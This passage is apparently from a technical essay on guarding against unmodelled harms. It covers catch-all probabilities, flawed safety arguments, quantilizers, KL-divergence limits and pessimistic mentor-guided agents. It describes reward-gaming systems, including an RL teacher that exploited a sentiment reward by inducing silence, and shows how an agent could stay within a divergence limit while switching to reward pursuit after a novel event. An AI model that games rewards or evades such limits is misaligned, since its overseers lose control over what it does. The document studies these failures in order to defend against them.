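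The agent's choices between bets determine her probabilities for these states and her utility for the unknown consequence. The engineer can bet that something outside the list will happen, even though nobody can describe it now, because people can settle the bet afterwards. If she values this bet the same as a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of the same prize, her probability for the unknown is 1 per cent. To find the utility, she compares known consequences with a promise to deliver the unknown one, whatever it turns out to be. The utility is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

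Karni and Vierø illustrate the model with a voyage from Spain to India. On the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope, the ship either arrives safely or sinks. The untried westward route might also end in something nobody has thought of. The traveller should choose the Cape if she considers the unknown outcome worse than a safe arrival and the probability that only the westward ship would sink is at least as high as the probability that only the Cape ship would. The unknown outcome affects her choice because she thinks only the westward route can lead to it.

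This theory measures an agent's beliefs but does not correct them. An engineer who assigns zero probability to "none of the above" satisfies all the axioms and still chooses policy B. The agents in Karni and Vierø's earlier model, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), always assign it zero probability, however many surprises they have had.

The axioms also do not fully determine what the engineer should believe after a surprise. When she discovers the leak, the relative probabilities of the outcomes she already knew about stay the same. The probability left for further unknowns may fall, because there is one fewer to find, or rise, because the discovery shows how little she understood. Karni and Vierø contrast the exploration of the Earth, which left fewer regions to discover, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which opened up new questions. They also summarise a model by Simon Grant and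 John Quiggin in which an agent reasons by induction that its awareness may be limited now because it has been limited before. This is a sensible reason to give unknowns a positive probability, but it does not determine how large that probability should be.

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) adds a dislike of actions that the agent does not understand. In its example, an oil trader would rather receive \$100 if a certain horse wins a race than if her oil contracts pay more than \$1.1 million. She would also rather receive \$100 if the horse loses than if the contracts pay \$1.1 million or less. Under expected utility, her first preference implies that the horse is more likely to win than the contracts are to pay more than \$1.1 million, and her second implies the opposite. But she may prefer the bets on the horse because she understands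 what decides the race much better than what decides the price of oil. Walker and Dietz call a consistent preference of this kind *ignorance aversion*.

An ignorance-averse engineer could reject policy B because she understands it less well than A, which is closer to how cautious people reason. But Walker and Dietz assume that the agent knows the range of possible payoffs. If the engineer believes that B's losses lie between 0 and 8, even extreme ignorance aversion cannot make B look worse than a certain loss of 8.

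A theory by Shiri Alon, which Karni and Vierø also describe, has a similar limitation. Alon's agent behaves as if there were one extra state in which every act has its worst known consequence. In the plant example, A would lose 10 in this state and B would lose 8, so B would remain the better choice however probable the state was.

### When the safety argument is wrong

A different way to allow for the unknown is to ask how likely the risk assessment itself is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Write $X$ for the catastrophe and $S$ for the argument being sound. Then

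$$P(X)=P(X\mid S)\,P(S)+P(X\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S).$$

In their main example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The two terms are then

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999\;+\;10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\;\approx\;10^{-9}+10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so making the report's own calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

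The effect is largest for very small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a 1 in 10 billion chance of disaster, the total probability would still be $10^{-14}$.

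As some evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also look separately at the *theory* behind an assessment, the *model* that applies it and the *calculation*. In the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo, the model failed. The designers understood the relevant physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

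Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider concluded that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. A flaw did come to light after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The corrected analysis lowered the upper limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater than claimed.

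The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards from a tolerable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the worst case would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term in the formula must be below about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They say we have very little idea what this probability is, and that claiming it is so low needs a separate argument.

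Independent arguments help. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The plant would need a second model that does not share the first one's omissions. A second team working from the same drawings would probably leave out the same part.

Some critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. This answers the critics, but it also implies that an allowance for the unknown can affect a decision only if it differs between the options.

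### What a catch-all outcome changes

Let an engineer add a catch-all outcome to the plant model, with probability ε and a loss of $M$ that is at least as large as every modelled loss. The rest of the model keeps its proportions and has a total probability of 1 − ε. A policy's expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_P[Z_\pi]+\varepsilon M.$$

If ε and $M$ are the same for every policy, the second term is the same too. The first term shrinks every policy's modelled loss by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and B still beats A. The same holds for expected utility with any utility function.

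CVaR behaves differently. If ε is below α, the catch-all fills part of the worst fraction α and modelled losses fill the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big(\varepsilon M+(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_{\alpha'}(Z_\pi)\Big),\qquad \alpha'=\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Policies therefore rank by their modelled CVaR at the smaller level α′. If ε is α or more, the catch-all fills the whole tail and every policy has a CVaR of exactly $M$, so CVaR cannot rank them.

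The change of level can reverse a ranking. For example, a third policy, C, loses 12 in 1 per cent of runs and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is 2.4 and B's is 4.8, so C is better. With a catch-all of probability 0.04, α′ is about 0.0104. At that level, C's modelled CVaR is 11.52 and B's is 8, so B is better. The ranking reverses even though the engineer has learned nothing about either policy, because the catch-all takes up most of the tail and CVaR now compares only the worst modelled losses. The catch-all does not reverse the ranking of A and B, because B has the lower modelled CVaR at every level.

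The catch-all can make chance constraints impossible to satisfy. If $M$ is above the permitted loss, the catch-all adds nearly ε to every policy's probability of a violation, so a rule that allows violations in 1 per cent of runs forbids every policy once ε exceeds 1 per cent.

To guide the choice between A and B, the catch-all has to differ between them. If the probabilities are $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, policy B has the lower expected loss only if, to a very close approximation,

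$$\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A<\frac{0.5-0.24}{M}=\frac{0.26}{M}.$$

| Assumed loss $M$ | Extra hazard above which A is better |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 385,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 3.8 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 3.8 billion |

With $M$ = 100,000, B is better only if its extra hazard is below about 2.6 in a million. CVaR at α = 0.05 gives about the same threshold. If an engineer penalises the square of the loss, the threshold falls to about 1 in 3.2 billion. Greater aversion to large losses makes the decision more sensitive to the guess.

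The formula from *Probing the Improbable* can give a value for the extra hazard. Suppose long experience has left no doubt about policy A, but the safety argument for B may be flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak per run. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the extra hazard is one in a million and B's expected loss is about 0.34, so B is better. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, B's expected loss is about 1.24, so A is better. The retraction estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so they don't determine which policy is better.

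### Attempts to measure the unknown

*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods physicists have used to try to quantify unknown errors in their measurements. The first, by William Press, treats each measurement as either good or completely wrong, and estimates the share of good ones from how well the measurements agree. The second, by José Luis Bernal and John Peacock, assumes that every measurement may be off by an unknown amount and may have a misstated margin of error. In Hatfield's three case studies, both methods gave extreme values a probability many orders of magnitude higher than a conventional analysis did. The two methods' probabilities usually differed by about a factor of ten.

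In a case study on laser fusion, physicists had expected a laser of about 1 megajoule to achieve *ignition*, where a reaction releases more energy than the laser puts in, but a 2-megajoule laser had not achieved it. Hatfield used 10 megajoules, give or take 1, as an illustrative new estimate of the energy needed. The conventional analysis gave a 90 per cent range of 9 to 12 megajoules, Press's method gave 7 to 33, and Bernal and Peacock's gave 4 to 73. After Hatfield had written this part, an experiment in August 2021 released about ten times as much energy as the previous best, which suggested that ignition needed less energy than some had feared. The wider ranges had covered this possibility much better than the conventional one.

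These methods work best if the unknown error has the form they assume. In one test, Hatfield simulated sets of four measurements and replaced one in each set with a random value. Press's method found the true value 90 per cent of the time and the conventional analysis 40 per cent, but, as Hatfield notes, the simulation produced errors in exactly the way Press's method assumes. In the fusion example, he also gave zero probability to any answer below 2 or above 100 megajoules. Even a method for unknown unknowns therefore needs a list of possible answers. Hatfield accepts that the methods are "still just models", and aims only to estimate tail probabilities to within an order of magnitude. For policy B, an error of that size could easily reverse the decision.

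Insurers price uncertain risks, so their record is a useful test. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, reviews that record for four kinds of catastrophe in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and finds that insurers do well with risks they have identified, even when data are scarce. For nuclear reactors, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned study at the time had put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Life insurers, who include pandemics in their models, also coped fairly well with COVID-19.

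Insurers did badly with risks they had not considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers \$32.5 billion. Afterwards, the premium per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers who covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Trout adds that governments and other businesses did not foresee these events any better.

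This record supports putting numbers on named hazards, but gives little support for putting one on "something else". The division partly reflects hindsight, since a risk that insurers had priced correctly would not appear on a list of surprises. Unlike the plant engineer, insurers can also fix their own $M$ by contract, through exclusions and payment limits that protect them but do not make the accident any smaller.

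A count of past surprises could replace the expert's guess. Karni and Vierø mention a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. After $N$ observations of $t$ different kinds, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is

$$\frac{1}{N+t+1}.$$

In the earlier example, policy A has a million runs and policy B has 1,000, each with two kinds of outcome. The rule puts the probability of a new kind of outcome at about one in a million for A and 1 in 1,003 for B. If every new kind of outcome carries a loss of 100,000, the expected loss is about 0.6 for A and 100 for B, so the engineer keeps A, as she did with the Burg entropy balls. B would need about 278,000 runs without a new kind of outcome to overtake A. Like those balls, the rule penalizes every new policy, safe or not. It also counts every new kind of outcome as a disaster, although most of them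 in a plant are probably harmless.

### Does the guess decide everything?

The main objection to a catch-all is that it can make the rest of the model almost irrelevant. All the engineer's work on ordinary accidents gives B an advantage of 0.26 in expected loss, and a change of 2.6 in a million in the guessed hazard cancels it. Someone who wants to keep A can propose a hazard of one in 100,000, and someone who wants B can propose one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting the lower figure would take more than a million clean runs.

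The assumed loss is just as open to manipulation. Anyone could block policy B by describing a larger disaster, unless the probability they give it falls at least as fast as the loss grows. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only where somebody has a reason for the probability, and a catch-all outcome is meant to cover harms for which nobody has one.

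*Big Bang, Low Bar* has a stronger reply to the complaint that the numbers are rough, which is that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide with whatever estimates they have. An engineer who refuses to guess and runs policy B is acting as though its extra hazard were below 0.26/$M$. If the engineer writes the number down, other people can at least challenge it.

The engineer's guess also only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. B's true extra hazard is 0.002, nearly 800 times the threshold for a loss of 100,000, so an estimate 700 times too low would still lead to policy A. But she must have some reason to think that B is more dangerous. If she gives both policies a catch-all probability of 0.002, which is exactly right for B, their expected losses are about 200.5 for A and 200.2 for B, so she chooses B, the policy that leaks.

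## Which guarantees cover harms that nobody specified?

An engineer who has never heard of the weak part may still know that the operators have run policy A for years and have hardly ever run policy B. Some methods use this kind of knowledge without requiring anyone to name a harm or guess its probability. They limit how far the system can depart from a *base policy*, a trusted way of acting such as the operators' own.

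### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented one such method, the *quantilizer*, at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. The base policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi_0(a)$, where an action can be a single command or a plan for a whole run. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the utility its model predicts and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities:

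$$\pi_q(a)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is among the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the last action kept would take the total past $q$, it gets only the probability left over, just as CVaR splits an atom. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this cap and restates Taylor's main guarantee, which follows in one line. For any cost $c(a)\ge0$,

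$$E_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,E_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 therefore raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and one with $q$ = 0.01 at most a hundredfold. The proof requires only that the cost is never negative, so these bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is.

Suppose the plant's operators choose policy B in one run out of 1,000 and policy A in the rest. The model still ranks B first.

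| Who chooses the policy | Share of runs under B | Probability of a leak per run | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, $q$ = 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 2.50 |
| Optimizer | 100% | 1 in 500 | 200.24 |

The quantilizer does worse than the operators here because its model is wrong about B. But the error causes a loss of 1.8 instead of almost 200, and the engineer got this protection without knowing about the leak.

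### Why a density ratio cap works here

CVaR's dual form also caps a density ratio, but it applies the cap to the model's probabilities. The quantilizer's cap applies to actions that somebody really takes. Let $T(\omega\mid a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $\omega$, whether or not the model includes that outcome. Then

$$\Pr_{\pi_q}(\omega)=\sum_a\pi_q(a)\,T(\omega\mid a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,T(\omega\mid a)=\frac1q\,\Pr_{\pi_0}(\omega).$$

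Nobody needs to calculate $T$, because it is the same on both sides. If the base policy never causes some disaster, the quantilizer never causes it either.

This requires the world to respond the same way no matter who acts. That assumption is reasonable for a valve, which opens the same way for an operator and a computer. It is less reasonable if attackers study the system and adapt to it, or if the same software runs in many plants at once, because the operators' record does not include those conditions.

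The bound holds for every utility function and every model at the same time, so selection cannot invalidate it. In the earlier example, one policy in 100 used a hidden hazard, and the best-scoring of a million policies was hazardous 48 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 would pick a hazardous policy about 4 per cent of the time, and no scoring error could raise this above 10 per cent.

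Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee to a designer who knows only the base policy's average cost. If $r$ is the largest factor by which a rule for choosing actions raises any action's probability, and the action raised by that factor carries all the hidden cost, the rule multiplies the expected cost by exactly $r$. The designer therefore has to cap $r$. Among all rules with a cap of $1/q$, the quantilizer achieves the highest predicted utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. Carey points out that many methods that mix imitation with optimization have no such cap. If they settle on a single action from a continuous range, that action had probability zero under the base policy, so the possible cost has no limit.

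The condition that costs are never negative matters when the model also omits benefits. Suppose the operators' habits do some hidden harm and some hidden good that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer may then keep the harmful habits and drop the good ones. If the hidden good from any action is at most $g$ and the base policy's average hidden loss, after subtracting the good, is at most $k$, Carey's extension of Taylor's theorem limits the quantilizer's average hidden loss to

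$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,g.$$

This grows without limit as $g$ does. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions. The bound on the probability of a particular disaster still holds, because a probability cannot be negative.

### Building and testing a quantilizer

How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to an author replying to readers of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Sampling gives the same cap without training. The designer draws 1,000 plans from the base policy, scores them, and picks one at random from the best 100. Each of the 1,000 draws produces plan $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$, and then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the designer picks $a$ with probability at most $10\,\pi_0(a)$. However, operators cannot write 1,000 plans before every run, so in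 practice the plans would come from a program that imitates the operators.

Carey tested quantilizers that learned to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks where the reward differed from the real aim. A car that should drive to a finish line got its reward for being far to the right, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards got its reward for leaning forwards, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks and did badly at the real aim. Quantilizers did better in every task. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The guarantee covers the exact distribution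 $\pi_q$, and a network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations only approximates it.

### Unsafe base policies, repeated choices and lost novelty

If the operators already ran policy B half the time, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 would run it every time. The leak rate would only double, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, but the cap would not prevent any of the leaks that an ordinary optimizer causes. The cap holds whether or not the base policy is safe, and some base policies clearly are not. The 2022 paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyzes power-seeking under several decision rules, including quantilization from a uniform distribution. That base policy makes all options equally likely, and nobody has reason to trust it.

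A defender can reply that people often have a long record of the base policy and none of a new policy, but the record has to be very long. To show that a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 causes a leak in at most one run out of 10,000, the engineer must show that the operators cause one in at most one run out of a million. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 million runs without a leak. Testing the quantilizer directly would take only about 30,000, but those runs could themselves cause leaks. The operators' record can also be reused for every later model and objective, whereas direct testing would have to be repeated for each.

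Repeated choices are a more serious difficulty, because the factors multiply. Suppose the operators skip the inspection after each run with independent probability one in ten, and the model predicts that skipping saves money. Ten skipped inspections in a row let a crack grow until the tank fails. Over ten runs, the operators would cause this with a probability of one in 10 billion. A quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 that chooses afresh after each run will skip every inspection, because skipping is exactly the top tenth of what the operators do. The tank is then certain to fail after ten runs, which makes failure $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the operators.

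The designer can avoid this by treating the plan for all ten runs as a single action. The cap of 10 then applies to the whole sequence, so the probability of ten skips is at most one in a billion. But the system also saves less money, because it skips just under three of the ten inspections on average. The longer the period, the more a fixed cap forces the system to behave like the operators. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

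Quantilizers also limit useful new actions. They cannot choose an action that the base policy never takes, however good it is. If the operators take an excellent action once in a million runs, a quantilizer with a cap of 100 takes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. The size of the loss depends on how the utilities of the operators' actions are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the average gain over the operators is 1.75 standard deviations at $q$ = 0.1, 2.67 at 0.01 and 3.37 at 0.001. More than half of the gain at 0.001 is already available at 0.1, so a cautious cap loses fairly little. If a few rare actions are enormously better than the rest, the same cap loses nearly all of their value.

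MIRI also considers the objection that a system with modest aims might delegate its task to a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to reach a modest target. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do, but this protection, like its protection against every other harm, is only as good as the base policy.

### Limits on Kullback–Leibler divergence

Developers of language models usually limit departures from a base policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a ratio cap. The difference is very large for rare disasters. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability $p$ and the new policy causes it with probability $x$. The new policy's divergence from the base policy is smallest if it raises every disastrous action by one common factor and lowers the others by another, which gives

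$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}.$$

A divergence limit of $K$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) permits any $x$ for which this is at most $K$. For a quick upper limit, note that $x\ln x+(1-x)\ln(1-x)$ is never below $-\ln2$, and that $-(1-x)\ln(1-p)$ is never negative. Therefore

$$x\;\le\;\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

If $K = 1$ and $p$ is one in a million, the right-hand side is 1.69/13.8, or about 12 per cent. Solving the original expression numerically gives the exact maximum, 9.5 per cent. With a ratio cap of 100, the maximum is only 0.01 per cent.

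| Disaster probability under the base policy | Maximum with a ratio cap of 100 | Maximum with a divergence of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 5.9% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 4.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the base policy becomes a thousand times safer, then under a ratio cap the system does too, but under a divergence limit the system becomes less than twice as safe in the lower rows. The logarithm in the divergence causes this difference, and it is also why a Kullback–Leibler ambiguity set could cover a very bad guess about the leak. Designers want an ambiguity set to include distributions that make a rare disaster likely, but they want a limit on behaviour to exclude them.

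Total variation reverses its role in the same way. A system whose total variation from the base policy is limited to 0.01 can still cause a disaster 1 per cent of the time, even if the base policy never causes it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under such a limit only actions that are optimal for the system's objective become more probable. They consider a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence much safer, because what is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

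The form of the reward also matters. If a designer subtracts λ times the divergence from the expected reward $U$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}$, so a badly overestimated action can gain an enormous factor. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the reward with its rank among the base policy's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor for each action is then

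$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\frac{e^{R(a)/\lambda}}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the rank. Its largest value is very close to $1/\lambda$, so the ideal solution has a ratio cap of about 10 for λ = 0.1 and about 100 for λ = 0.01. As the 2025 paper reports, only the top 23 per cent of outputs gain probability in the first case and the top 5 per cent in the second. The result resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cut-off, which suggests that developers could get much of a quantilizer's protection from training methods close to those they already use.

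### When the base policy is an imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the system's base policy. For a language model, the base policy is usually a network trained to predict human text, and it may assign some probability to actions that people would never take.

Suppose the plant's operators never open a certain valve, but a program trained on their records assigns a 0.5 per cent probability to opening it. By the usual standard the program is a good imitation, since the operators' divergence from the program is only 0.005 nats. A system that copies the program exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operators. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that closeness to an imitation does not imply closeness to the people it imitates. A ratio cap has the same weakness, since under a cap of 100 the system could open the valve half the time.

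The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that more training data would solve this. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. It gives each hypothesis an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

For any such hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some new event $E$ happens and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the system's reward. Describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, which is small if $E$ and the reward are simple. Because $E$ has never happened, both hypotheses have made the same predictions, and no amount of data can have changed their relative weights. At least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the switch. A system that waits for $E$ and then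 pursues its reward diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ is 100, this is about 69 nats.

More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

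Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. A copy of the language model Mixtral played a student, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and the teacher's divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing and the neutral scores would accumulate. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little.

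A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one human teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The 10-nat teacher had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 judged the conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral's to the 10-nat teacher's about 85 per cent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total limit contained at least as high a proportion of silence, so a lower average divergence per word did not reduce the silence.

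The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows that a system can redirect an imitation into simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small penalty, but the behaviour was only mildly bad, and the test did not depend on an unprecedented event. Language models also tend to continue any pattern already in the text, which may explain why the penalty for silence was small without the Bayesian argument.

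The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis implies that the operators never open the valve, the imitator gives opening it probability zero. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the operators, μ, is in the set, then the imitator's probability $\nu(a)$ never exceeds $\mu(a)$, and so

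$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\nu)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\mu).$$

Any divergence limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator is then at least as strict relative to the operators. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

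### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to the agent's model of the world. Their agent learns from a person, called the mentor, and can learn to do better than the mentor. At each step it does the following.

1. It updates its probabilities for a large class of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far.
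2. It collects the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over this set. This reward is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

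The main theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ be a model that makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The ratio of their probabilities, $c_E$, therefore stays constant until $E$ happens. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the agent's set of models, any action that brings about $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will prefer any action with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, it will defer to the mentor.

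It remains to show that $\mu_E$ stays in the set. The agent's probability for the true model can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to a fraction $1/m$ of its initial value $w(\mu)$ is at most $1/m$. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The designer does not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. If the mentor would never cause it, it will probably never happen. The proof, like that of the theorem about imitators, uses a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until something new happens. Such a hypothesis protects an agent that assumes the worst, although a system that seeks out whatever its imitator cannot rule out can exploit it.

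The threshold β may have to be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of 1 per cent and $\mu_E$ with 0.001 per cent, limiting the chance of causing $E$ to 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model, so that a lower β would be enough. But a designer who has not thought of $E$ cannot calculate $c_E$, and so cannot tell whether a particular β is high enough.

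Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, their agent in the long run earns at least as much as the mentor and defers with a probability that approaches zero. In earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett, which they cite, extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. These results do not bound how long this takes, so the agent may need its mentor for a very long time. The agent is also as cautious about useful novelties as about dangerous ones, because it cannot tell them apart in advance.

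The theorem also assumes that the class of world-models contains both the true model and $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. This deals with missing outcomes by making the list of possible worlds almost unlimited, but it also makes the agent impossible to compute in practice. The agent is tractable only with a very simple class, which may leave out the models that the proof requires.

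Suppose the plant's agent has just two world-models. In the first, which has a probability of 99 per cent, policy B is harmless. In the second, running B even once ends all reward. With β = 0.95 the agent considers only the first model and runs B, but with β = 0.995 it considers both and stays with A. If an engineer included only the original plant model, with various rates for the ordinary accidents, the agent would run B at any β.

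The theorem defines an event by the history and the agent's next action, so the event to avoid here is running B, not the leak that follows in one run out of 500. If the mentor runs B once without a leak, running B is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem's guarantee no longer covers it.

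## Can a system notice that its model has failed before harm is done?

Each guarantee so far depends on a condition. CVaR needs a model that gives the catastrophe some probability, the scenario approach needs samples from the real process, and the pessimistic agent needs a rich enough class of world-models. An engineer who cannot prove the condition in advance could check it while the system runs and stop the system if the check fails.

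### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich's group at Oregon State University needed this kind of check when they built a program to identify insects from freshwater streams. The program learned 54 groups of insects from photographs and did well on new photographs of the same groups. But real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program had to assign each one to one of its 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting images on which the program had low confidence. The program then made two kinds of error, rejecting known insects and accepting novel objects. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that the two error rates were equal, both were above 20 per cent.

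An *anomaly detector* is a separate program that learns what familiar inputs look like and gives stranger inputs a higher score. The system rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold. In a test that Dietterich reported in 2017, a detector learned the letters A and B and then had to tell them apart from the other 24. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the other letters, it had to reject 50 per cent of the genuine As and Bs. This result is nearly a decade old and comes from one detector on a small data set, so it does not show how well current methods perform.

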